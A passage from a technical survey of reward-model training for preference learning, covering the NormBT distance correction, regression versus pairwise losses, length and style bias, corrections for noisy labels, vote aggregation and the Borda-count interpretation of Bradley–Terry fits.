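The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

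μ / (‖d‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. Training treats the whole factor as a constant, since otherwise it could lower the loss simply by moving the two vectors apart. The method costs almost nothing because the scorer has already computed both vectors.

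If the average distance is 5, the two pairs in the example get factors of 0.5 and 5. Both then change the weights by the same amount, and their score gaps move by 0.31 and 0.03. The distant pair's gap still moves ten times as far as the close pair's, down from a hundred times without the correction.

Xie and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Unified-Feedback combines many public datasets, and Skywork-Reward-Preference is a smaller, curated collection. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

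| Model and training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning, where the pairs are closest. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave gains of 5.2 points in reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 points on average (standard error 0.6). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

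The ablations used Gemma 2B and Unified-Feedback. Measuring distance by cosine similarity removed the gain in reasoning (75.4%), and averaging the vectors of all tokens instead of using the last one lowered accuracy to 71.0%. Both results fit the derivation, because the head uses only the last token's vector. Without the running average, accuracy in reasoning fell to 65.0%. Part of that fall may come from a lower effective learning rate, since dividing by the raw distance rescales the whole loss. Gradient clipping alone gave 78.0% accuracy, with about half the gain from NormBT.

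The same experiments also tested the two losses that use preference strength, measured here as the difference in ratings. The margin term lowered average accuracy by about one point for both models. Weighting raised it by 0.3 points for Gemma and lowered it by 0.4 for Llama, so the advantage Wang and colleagues found for weighting at 70 billion parameters did not carry over to these models.

NormBT helped less on some harder tests. On RM-Bench, Gemma's overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0%, but its accuracy on code stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing. Stronger updates on close pairs evidently did not enable a 2-billion-parameter model to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

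Giving close pairs more weight also amplifies their labelling errors. If the average distance is 5, a mislabelled pair of near-duplicates at a distance of 0.1 counts fifty times as much as an average pair. Xie and colleagues warn about noisy data and near-duplicates, and their datasets leave out pairs with equal ratings. They trained every weight in both models, so their results don't show whether the correction helps a head on a frozen embedding.

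### Regression and pairwise training

At 70 billion parameters, the best regression scorer that Wang and colleagues trained was almost level with their best purely pairwise one (93.0% and 92.7% on RewardBench). Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, made the same comparison with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once with the plain pairwise loss on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression was more accurate for 37 of the 40, by 13 points on average. Grouped by size, the average RewardBench scores were:

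| Parameters | Models | Regression | Pairwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | 3 | 61.2% | 60.0% | 1.1 |
| 1 to 3 billion | 9 | 67.8% | 61.3% | 6.5 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6% | 60.7% | 16.9 |
| Above 6 billion | 21 | 80.4% | 64.1% | 16.3 |

In Ahrabian and colleagues' full results, the difference is close to zero for the smallest models and widest for the largest one, Falcon3 10B, at 85.9% against 57.7%. These results don't support their claim that the difference is much smaller for stronger models, which would explain why it disappears at 70 billion parameters. They give Qwen2.5 7B (86.5% against 76.1%) and Gemma 2 9B (88.1% against 72.3%) as examples.

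A likelier explanation is that pairwise training mostly failed. The pairwise averages stay near 60% at every size, and guessing would score about 50%. Ahrabian and colleagues got 56.9% from pairwise training with Llama 3.2 3B, while Xie and colleagues got 75% and 80% with the same model and loss. A major difference is that Xie and colleagues had 80,000 pairs and Ahrabian and colleagues had fewer than 7,000.

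The two methods also had unequal conditions:

- The regression scorers trained for two passes over about 20,000 rated responses, which is roughly 625 updates at their batch size of 64. The pairwise scorers had one pass over 6,766 pairs, or about 106 updates.
- Each rated response came with five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each pair came with one verdict.
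- The regression scorers predicted all five ratings, and Ahrabian and colleagues combined them using the weights that best matched a validation set of human comparisons. The regression scorers therefore learned from comparisons too. Negative weights were allowed, so the combination could subtract points for verbosity.

The fitted combination may have made a large difference. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained Gemma 2B by regression on HelpSteer2, but their scorer reached only 55.8%, against 64.6% for Ahrabian and colleagues. They probably scored this baseline the way they score their own method, with a plain average of the predicted ratings, which rewards verbosity as much as correctness.

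Regression on the ratings looks like the safer choice for a developer who has only a few thousand pairs and ratings of the same responses. The experiments don't show that ratings are the better target when pairs are plentiful.

### Choosing the base model

The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 78.6%, ahead of two larger models, Llama 3.2 3B (77.7%) and the older Qwen1.5 7B (75.2%). Gemma 2B scored 64.6%, and its successor Gemma 2 2B scored 78.0%. All 40 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but a newer small model may still beat an older large one.

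A scorer's accuracy also depends on how far its starting model has been trained. A scorer built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B model reached 72.9%, while one built on a version fine-tuned on demonstrations reached 84.2%. Accuracy was slightly lower with later versions, at 81.6% after preference training and 80.2% after subsequent reinforcement learning. A developer can narrow the choice of starting model before training a scorer, since a regression on four benchmark results (two for coding, one for toxicity and one for following instructions) and the number of parameters predicted scorers' accuracy with an average error of about 3%.

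### Training on both kinds of target

Zhang and colleagues train one model with two linear heads, one on preference pairs with the pairwise loss and the other on several ratings by regression. The total loss is the sum of the two heads' losses, and the pairs and ratings can come from different datasets. With Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the pairwise head reached 71.0% on RewardBench, compared with 64.2% for a scorer trained on the pairs alone. The regression head also improved, from 55.8% to 65.4%.

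The pairwise head improves because both heads take the same vector as input. The regression loss changes the model that produces this vector, and the pairwise head can use any new features that result. If the embedding is frozen, the total loss splits into two separate problems, so training the linear heads together gives the same result as training them apart. A two-layer network with a shared hidden layer could still benefit from joint training on a frozen embedding.

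Zhang and colleagues prove that joint training gives lower errors for both heads when there is enough data. But the jointly trained scorer was also trained on about 20,000 human-rated responses that were not used for the pairwise scorer. A fairer test would turn those ratings into extra preference pairs for the pairwise scorer. The jointly trained scorer was at least more robust when used to choose among many responses. As the number of candidates rose to about 400, the pairwise scorer's picks got worse, as judged by a larger reward model, while the jointly trained scorer's picks kept improving.

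### Length and style

A scorer can learn to favour long or well-formatted responses if these features often go with the chosen response. The dependence on distance makes this more likely early in training. Suppose an embedding has one feature for length and one for correctness, which vary independently, and the weights of a linear head start at zero:

| | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference within a pair | 10 | 1 |
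| Pairs in which it favours the chosen response | 60% | 95% |
| Relative effect on the gap after one step | 22 | 1 |
| Effect on the gap after full training | 0.41 | 2.94 |

The first step moves each weight in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. That average is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 for length and 0.9 for correctness. Multiplying each average by the feature's difference within a pair gives effects of 20 and 0.9, so at first the scorer ranks almost entirely by length. After full training, each feature's effect equals the log-odds that the response it favors is chosen, and correctness has seven times the effect of length.

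NormBT would not help in this example because all the pairs are about equally far apart. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would help, and a developer using a frozen embedding can do this before training starts.

RM-Bench measures how much a scorer relies on style by pairing correct and incorrect answers written in several styles, from short plain text to long text with headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in normal pairs, and the plainer style in hard pairs. The Gemma 2B scorer that Xie and colleagues trained with the plain loss got 84.6% of the easy pairs right, 59.5% of the normal pairs and 29.5% of the hard pairs. In about 70% of the hard pairs, then, it scored the more elaborate, incorrect answer higher. NormBT raised accuracy on the hard pairs only to 32.5%.

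Length can help predict preference even when chosen and rejected responses have similar average lengths. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied HH-RLHF, where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Giving their best scorer each response's length as an extra input still raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, possibly because people prefer longer answers to some requests and short refusals to others, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. To check whether a scorer relies on length, a developer can measure its accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

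Oprea and Bâra tested ten models, eight of them below 1 billion parameters. Their best scorer, a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, reached 72% accuracy, slightly better than two models of about 7 billion parameters (69% and 70%). Adding a toxicity score raised its accuracy to 78%, and then adding length, refusals and the similarity between prompt and response raised it to 83%. The toxicity score supplies a judgement that a small scorer may not learn from pairs alone. But hand-picked features can also give the scorer a shortcut, as when a direct input for length makes it easier to reward length.

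### Scorers on frozen embeddings

Sun and colleagues could complete more than 12,000 training runs because they trained only small models on embeddings. They varied the language model, dataset, sampling method, error rate, number of labels and type of scorer, with five random seeds for each combination. Besides two-layer-style neural networks, they tried LightGBM, a standard program that builds many small decision trees. They used it only as a classifier on single responses, because the Bradley–Terry loss requires a scorer that processes both responses with the same weights and learns from the difference.

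With moderately noisy labels, the classifiers picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry networks at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs, and they improved more steadily as the data grew. The judges were again reward models, whose preferences may be easier for a small scorer to imitate than people's. The experiments compared only scorers that use embeddings, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by freezing the language model.

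### What curation can replace

Careful selection of pairs can make up for a good deal of model size. Wang and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B stayed below 60% on Chat-Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult chat questions, when trained on HH-RLHF or two other public datasets. Trained on the more carefully labelled HelpSteer2, it exceeded 80%. The scorers of Xie and colleagues allow a similar comparison at small sizes, since both datasets supplied 80,000 pairs. With the plain pairwise loss, they scored:

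| RewardBench category | Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B, Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 81.3% | 95.5% | 86.0% |
| Chat-Hard | 40.4% | 73.4% | 49.9% | 78.3% |
| Safety | 78.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| Reasoning | 75.4% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 67.1% |

On Chat-Hard, the curated data raised accuracy by about 30 points, and Gemma 2B overtook the 70-billion-parameter scorers trained on noisier data. Some of this gain may come from the training data resembling the test. GPT-4 labelled part of Chat-Hard, and Wang and colleagues found that Skywork's training data also appears to contain GPT-4 labels. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork scorer beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on the questions labelled by GPT-4, but by at most 2 points on those labelled by people.

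The curated data improved some results, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell for both models, and accuracy on reasoning fell for Llama. Curation can remove wrong labels and balance length and style between chosen and rejected responses, which makes those features less useful as shortcuts. But it cannot add a distinction that a frozen embedding lacks, and a correct label on a pair of programs does not give a small model the ability to check code.

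Careful filtering also cannot make up for having too few pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference is heavily filtered, yet Ahrabian and colleagues' three models of about half a billion parameters scored only 58–62% after pairwise training on it, and below 50% on Chat-Hard. Models ten times as large did little better on the same pairs, so the small number of pairs and updates probably limited the scorers more than their size did.

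## Wrong and uncertain labels

A stored verdict can be misleading for three reasons. The judge may have made a *mistake*, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The pair may be a *close call*, on which a careful judge would choose differently on another day. Or the judge may have a *bias*, such as a liking for long answers, which pushes many verdicts in the same direction. Software can also introduce mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

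The Bradley–Terry model attributes every disagreement between labels to a small score gap. Labeling mistakes therefore make two responses look closer in quality than they are, and labelers' biases become part of the score. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models mistakes as random label reversals, and separately models uncertainty about which of two similarly good responses is better as noise that depends on the reward gap.

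### What agreement rates reveal

Suppose every pair has a clear right answer and two judges each get it wrong independently at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2A − 1

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, with one another | 72.6% | 16% |
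| Researchers with the annotators of HH-RLHF | 63% | 25% |
| Wu's participants with the stored HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% |

These error rates are only one possible explanation for the level of agreement. If nobody ever made a mistake and every pair were a close call that split judges 84 to 16, agreement would also be about 73%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of noisy pairs in real datasets at 20–40%, but such figures do not separate wrong labels from close calls. To measure mistakes, a developer can mix in pairs whose answer would be obvious to any careful judge.

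Asking annotators to look over their own choices may not catch many mistakes. Wu had 50 people compare responses. In 200 trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of those trials, they wrote a justification without noticing the swap. The page showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot than if it had shown both.

Part of AI judges' disagreement with people is clearly bias. The four small models that Yu and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.16 to 0.42 with human labels of whether a passage was relevant, and 0.09 to 0.24 on a four-grade scale. They rated passages too high far more often than too low, and shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its rating. Changing the order of the passages made the models contradict themselves in nearly a third of pairs where one passage was among the best and the other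 was irrelevant, so their contradictions were not limited to close calls.

### Random flips

The simplest model of mistakes reverses each verdict independently with probability ε. If careful judges prefer A to B with probability p, the data record a win for A either when the verdict favours A and survives, or when it favours B and flips:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Large gaps shrink the most:

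| True probability | True gap | Recorded probability | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

However much better one response is, the recorded gap cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for this flip rate.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

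If ε is below one half, q and p are therefore on the same side of one half, so the better response still wins most of its comparisons. If ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and if ε is above one half, the worse response wins most of the comparisons.

The guarantee covers only pairs that judges compare directly. Suppose A's true score is 4 points above D's, and B's is 3 points above D's. Judges compare A with D directly, but they link B to D only through two intermediate responses, in three steps of 1 point each. If 20% of labels are flipped, the fitted gap between A and D shrinks from 4 to 1.32, while each 1-point gap shrinks to 0.57, which puts B 1.71 above D. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would rank B above A, even with unlimited data and the same flip rate on every pair.

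Flips also raise the number of verdicts a developer needs. They multiply the margin, the distance from an even split, by 1 − 2ε, and in Lee's approximate formula the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Finding the winner of a pair that splits judges 75 to 25 takes about 42 verdicts without flips, 117 with 20% flips, and 25 times the original number with 40% flips.

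### Errors that depend on the pair

A biased judge does not reverse verdicts evenly. If judges reverse verdicts for A at rate ε_A and verdicts for B at rate ε_B, the recorded probability is

q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p)

Suppose A is short and accurate, B is long and contains an error, and 70% of careful judges prefer A. Judges who like length reverse 40% of the verdicts that should go to A and none of those that should go to B, so A wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of comparisons. Only 28% of all verdicts are reversed, but the majority now favours the worse response, and more verdicts from the same judges would only reinforce the wrong order. The scorer uses the same weights for every response, so it will also apply the preference for length to other pairs.

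If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the order within each pair stays the same even when the rate varies from pair to pair. But the score gaps then shrink by different amounts, so responses on a topic where judges are careless will seem closer in quality than they are.

### Pairs with a single label

Flipped labels make score gaps too small, but having only one label per pair can make them too large. If the two scores in a pair start equal and are trained directly as free parameters with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap reaches about 4.6 after 500 steps, 6.9 after 5,000 and 9.2 after 50,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap and multiplies the implied odds by about ten, even though the evidence is still a single label.

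A penalty on large gaps stops the growth, but the strength of the penalty then determines the size of the gap. If the developer adds (α/2) · gap² to the loss, the gap settles at about 1.6 for α = 0.1, 3.4 for α = 0.01 and 5.2 for α = 0.001.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what such gaps do to a policy. When training balances the reward against a penalty of strength τ for drifting from the starting model, the best policy is

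π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

If the gap between two responses' scores is infinite, the worse one gets probability zero, whatever the value of τ. The drift penalty therefore stops working when the data look certain, which often happens by chance in small samples. A single verdict always looks certain, and if 80% of judges prefer one response, three verdicts will still be unanimous 52% of the time.

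They argue that an ordinary reward model avoids the problem because it underfits. Regularisation keeps the gaps between its scores finite, which also restrains the policy trained on it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls each gap towards a fixed target. In a test with three possible responses and one verdict on each pair, DPO ended up always choosing the undefeated response at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. Overfitting is easiest in a toy problem with free parameters, so this result is little evidence of how fast a language model would overfit in the same way.

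The replies mostly agree about the problem but disagree with the proposed fix. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes the scenario as fairly realistic, since datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. It shows that DPO's loss can be lowest for policies that favour responses absent from the training data, and proposes training the policy to match a reward model instead. This helps only if something limits the gaps between the reward model's own scores. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* replaces Bradley–Terry with a model that always has a unique best fit.

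Two other replies criticise IPO. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that its fixed target gap is too large for close pairs and too small for clear ones. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO limits only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still move far from those of the starting model.

The same squared error could train a scorer, with the loss (gap − m)² for a fixed target m. If a pair has many labels and A wins a share q of them, the best gap is m(2q − 1). Random flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2ε, which changes only the unit. But these gaps are linear in probabilities rather than log-odds, so they don't add up along a chain of comparisons. In the example with A, B and D, this loss would rank B above A even if every label were clean.

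### Corrections in the loss

*Label smoothing* gives every pair a soft label of 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

With label smoothing, the loss for a single label is lowest at a finite gap, log((1 − ε)/ε), so the gap no longer grows without limit. But smoothing worsens the shrinkage caused by real flips, because it acts like a second round of flips. With 20% of labels flipped and ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 in the data and 0.64 in the target, and the learned gap falls to 0.59.

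The second correction puts an *error rate in the likelihood*, so that the scorer predicts the label as recorded:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(gap) + ε σ(−gap)]

Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people's error rate does not fall to zero as the difference between two clips grows. Half of random answers are right by luck, so ε = 0.05. With the right ε and enough labels, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals the true p, which restores the clean gaps and corrects the ranking of A and B in the chain example. The value of this loss is biased, as *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) objects, but the scores that minimise it are not biased when the flip model is right.

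Wang, Liu and colleagues arrive at the same correction by another route. They first show how to recover the clean gap from the gap g that a plain scorer learns from noisy labels:

clean gap = log[(e^g − a) / (1 − a·e^g)], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

From this they derive the loss −log[(e^gap + a) / (e^gap + 1)], which differs from the error-rate loss only by a constant. Its gradient is small when the scores strongly contradict a label. At a gap of −4 and ε = 0.2, the derivative is −0.05, compared with −0.98 for the plain loss. Training therefore treats such a label as a probable mistake, which helps unless the label is right and the scorer is wrong.

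The third option is the *noise-corrected loss* that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derived for DPO and extended to reward models:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(gap) − ε L(−gap)] / (1 − 2ε), where L(gap) = −log σ(gap)

Averaged over random flips, it equals the plain loss on clean labels. Since L(−gap) = L(gap) + gap, it simplifies to

loss = L(gap) − ε / (1 − 2ε) · gap

For ε = 0.2, the extra term in the loss is −gap/3, which pushes the gap in the labelled direction with constant force. Pushes in opposite directions balance at the true gap when a pair has many labels, but a single label has no opposing push, so the gap grows in proportion to training time rather than to the logarithm of training time.

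For a pair with a true gap of 2.20 and 20% flips, with ε set to 0.2 wherever the loss uses it, the results are:

| Loss | Learned gap, many labels | Learned gap, one label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.05 | No limit |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Error rate in the likelihood | 2.20 | No limit |
| Noise-corrected | 2.20 | No limit, and faster growth |

No loss in the table solves both problems. To get meaningful score gaps from one label per pair, a developer needs both an error rate in the likelihood and a penalty on the weights, as Christiano and colleagues used.

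Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate ε by cross-validation. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates it by fitting the reward on four fifths of the comparisons, freezing it, and then fitting the flip rate and the unit of the scores on the rest. Estimating the flip rate on the training pairs would make it too low, because the reward has partly fitted their wrong labels. The held-out data must include some pairs with lopsided odds, because flips limit how far the odds can get from even, and only those pairs show the limit. Near even odds, the effect of flips is hard to distinguish from that of a smaller unit.

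Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating the error rate ε is harmless if every true preference is certain. When some pairs are close calls, overestimating it does harm. For example, if careful judges split 75 to 25 on a pair and nobody makes mistakes, a model that assumes ε = 0.3 can predict a split of at most 70 to 30. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then infinite, so the model treats a moderate preference as certain.

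None of these corrections removes a bias, because they all assume that flips are equally likely in both directions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. It tests this on flips generated by a logistic model of those features, which suits the method. With real judges, the labels alone cannot show whether long answers win because people are biased or because the long answers are better, so somebody has to supply a set of trusted verdicts.

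A more complex correction may also add little. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used simulations to compare its method, which gives suspicious labels less weight, with a noise-aware likelihood. The weighting method's relative error was only about 0.004 lower, both when labels were flipped at random and when the flips depended on features. Every method was tuned with clean validation data.

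### Experiments with known flip rates

Wu trained scorers on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping a known share of the labels. For a DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters, accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by 0.9 points with 10% swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where the scorer was guessing. The average score gap shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, it halved at 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma 2 2B. The flip formula predicts that at 33% every gap should eventually shrink by about two thirds or more, so Gemma's gaps shrank less than predicted. After a single pass of training, gaps are probably still below their final size even with clean labels.

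Although accuracy fell only slightly with 30% of labels swapped, the scorer ordered 20% of test pairs differently from the clean scorer, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The test labels also contain errors, so the flip formula applies to them too. If 15% of them are wrong, a measured loss of 4.5 points corresponds to a true loss of 6.4.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the signal, whereas swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu concludes that mistakes on ambiguous pairs do the most harm. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, while an undecided judge would reverse only about half, so it resembles a consistent bias on hard pairs more than indecision.

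Wrong labels seem to do more harm in smaller datasets. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 with a loss for graded preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so making half of the labels random is equivalent to flipping roughly 25% of them. The resulting drop of 8.6 points is about twice what Wu found at 30%. HelpSteer2 has far fewer pairs, so errors have less chance to cancel out, and training for five passes gave the model more chance to memorise wrong labels.

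Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the corrections themselves. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B on two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, and used each scorer to pick the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then judged how often the pick beat the language model's default response. Averaged over the four combinations, the win rates were:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
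|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Noise-corrected | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Error rate in the likelihood | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Label smoothing barely differs from the plain loss, which is expected when only the order of the scores matters. The noise-corrected loss and the loss with the error rate in the likelihood have the same ideal scores, yet the second did much better. This is probably because its derivative shrinks when the scores strongly contradict a label, while the derivative of the noise-corrected loss stays constant and keeps moving the scores towards that label. The results have no error bars, and best-of-20 selection could not show whether any of the losses recovered the right gaps between scores.

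### Repeated judgements

Collecting several verdicts on each pair works well against mistakes and badly against bias. The table shows how often the recorded label favours the better response, using a clear pair with 20% mistakes, a close call that splits judges 55 to 45, and the pair from the example of judges who like length:

| Pair | One verdict | Majority of five | Three verdicts, kept only if unanimous |
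|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with mistakes | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Close call | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| Biased judges | 42% | 35% | 28% |

When two items are close in quality, a majority vote still produces the label "A is better", which is not much more reliable than a single verdict. A soft label based on the vote share avoids this, but a few votes can be unanimous by chance. Adding one imaginary vote to each side helps, because it turns a 3–0 result into 0.8 instead of 1.

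The calculation assumes independent verdicts. Asking the same AI judge five times mostly repeats its errors, and several AI judges may share a bias. Some pairs are also too close to settle by collecting more verdicts. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, 17.6% of pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less, which by the formula would each need more than 260 verdicts.

### When filtering by agreement hurts

Dropping pairs on which judges disagree, as the team behind HelpSteer2-Preference did, also makes the remaining labels look more certain than the judges were. If n judges vote independently and only unanimous pairs survive, the odds in the filtered data are

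qⁿ / (1 − q)ⁿ

so the log-odds are n times as large as before. With three judges:

| Split among judges | Share of such pairs kept | Split among kept labels | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 28% | 77–23 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 75–25 | 44% | 96–4 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 90–10 | 73% | 99.9–0.1 | 2.20 | 6.59 |

If every pair had the same three judges, filtering would preserve the order of the scores, and dividing the gaps by three would restore their original scale. In practice, the number of judges often varies and developers mix filtered datasets with unfiltered ones, so no single factor corrects all the gaps. Where judges share a bias, filtering also makes the wrong label more dominant.

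A developer with only one label per pair can filter out labels that conflict with a model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) went further and reversed such labels, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarisation dataset. Policies trained by DPO after the reversal beat the starting model 55.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, up from 51.0%, and 60.2% of the time on summaries, up from 59.4%. The reversal therefore probably corrected more labels than it spoiled, though the paper notes that these pairs mix wrongly labelled ones with hard ones.

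Filtering or reversing labels in this way also brings back the problem of unlimited score gaps. Once a developer has removed or reversed every label that contradicts a scorer's ranking, the ranking matches all the remaining labels, so further training on those pairs with the plain loss can keep widening the gaps.

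## Contradictory preferences

More labels average out random errors, but they do not help when the preferences themselves contradict every possible set of scores. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in two thirds of comparisons. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, however many verdicts the developer collects. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must equal its wins in the data. Each response here wins one of its two comparisons with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, a total of 1, and equal scores give the same total. The average loss is log 2 = 0.693. A model free to predict 2/3 for each pair would reach

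−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637

Such a cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose a third of judges go by accuracy and rank the responses A, B, C. Another third go by tone and rank them B, C, A, and the rest go by brevity and rank them C, A, B. A then beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity.

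### Groups with different preferences

Contradictory preferences can also hide in data that a single score fits perfectly. Suppose 40% of judges favour A by a gap of 10 and 60% favour B by a gap of 2, and each judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If we read the gaps as utilities, A is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. But B wins a comparison with probability

0.4 · σ(−10) + 0.6 · σ(2) = 0.00002 + 0.528 = 0.53

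so B gets the higher score, by 0.11. The fit reproduces the 53% exactly and gives no sign that the judges form two groups.

Raising the minority's gap from 10 to 100 would change almost nothing, because those judges already choose A nearly every time. But if the majority's gap were 1 instead of 2, those judges would choose B only 73% of the time, B would win 44% of comparisons overall, and A would get the higher score. The strength of a preference therefore affects the result only when it is weak enough that judges sometimes choose the option they like less.

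### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe what the Bradley–Terry loss does with such data in general. They call anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the scorer's input *hidden context*, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge used. Their theorem states that the learned scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century:

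BC(y) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means

BC(y) = average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

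The theorem has conditions that real training meets only roughly:

- The data contain unlimited verdicts.
- The developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same pool. Best-of-N pairs break this condition, as does a chain of comparisons that leaves some pairs out.
- The scorer can give each response any score, without shared weights that tie scores together.
- A finite best fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure this with a small penalty on large scores.

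The ranking depends on which responses are in the pool as well as on the judges. Suppose the pool contains the same cycle plus two paraphrases of B, which judges treat exactly like B. Against the other four responses, A now wins 58% of comparisons on average, each version of B wins 50% and C wins 42%. A comes first because it beats the answer that appears most often. Adding two paraphrases of C instead would put B first. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce such near-duplicates, so the scores can depend on how often the generator repeated an answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows a similar effect in survey data about electric cars, where changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which one ranked first.

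Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example with two groups, the vote would reduce B's 53% to the label "B is better".

### A fair rule or lost information

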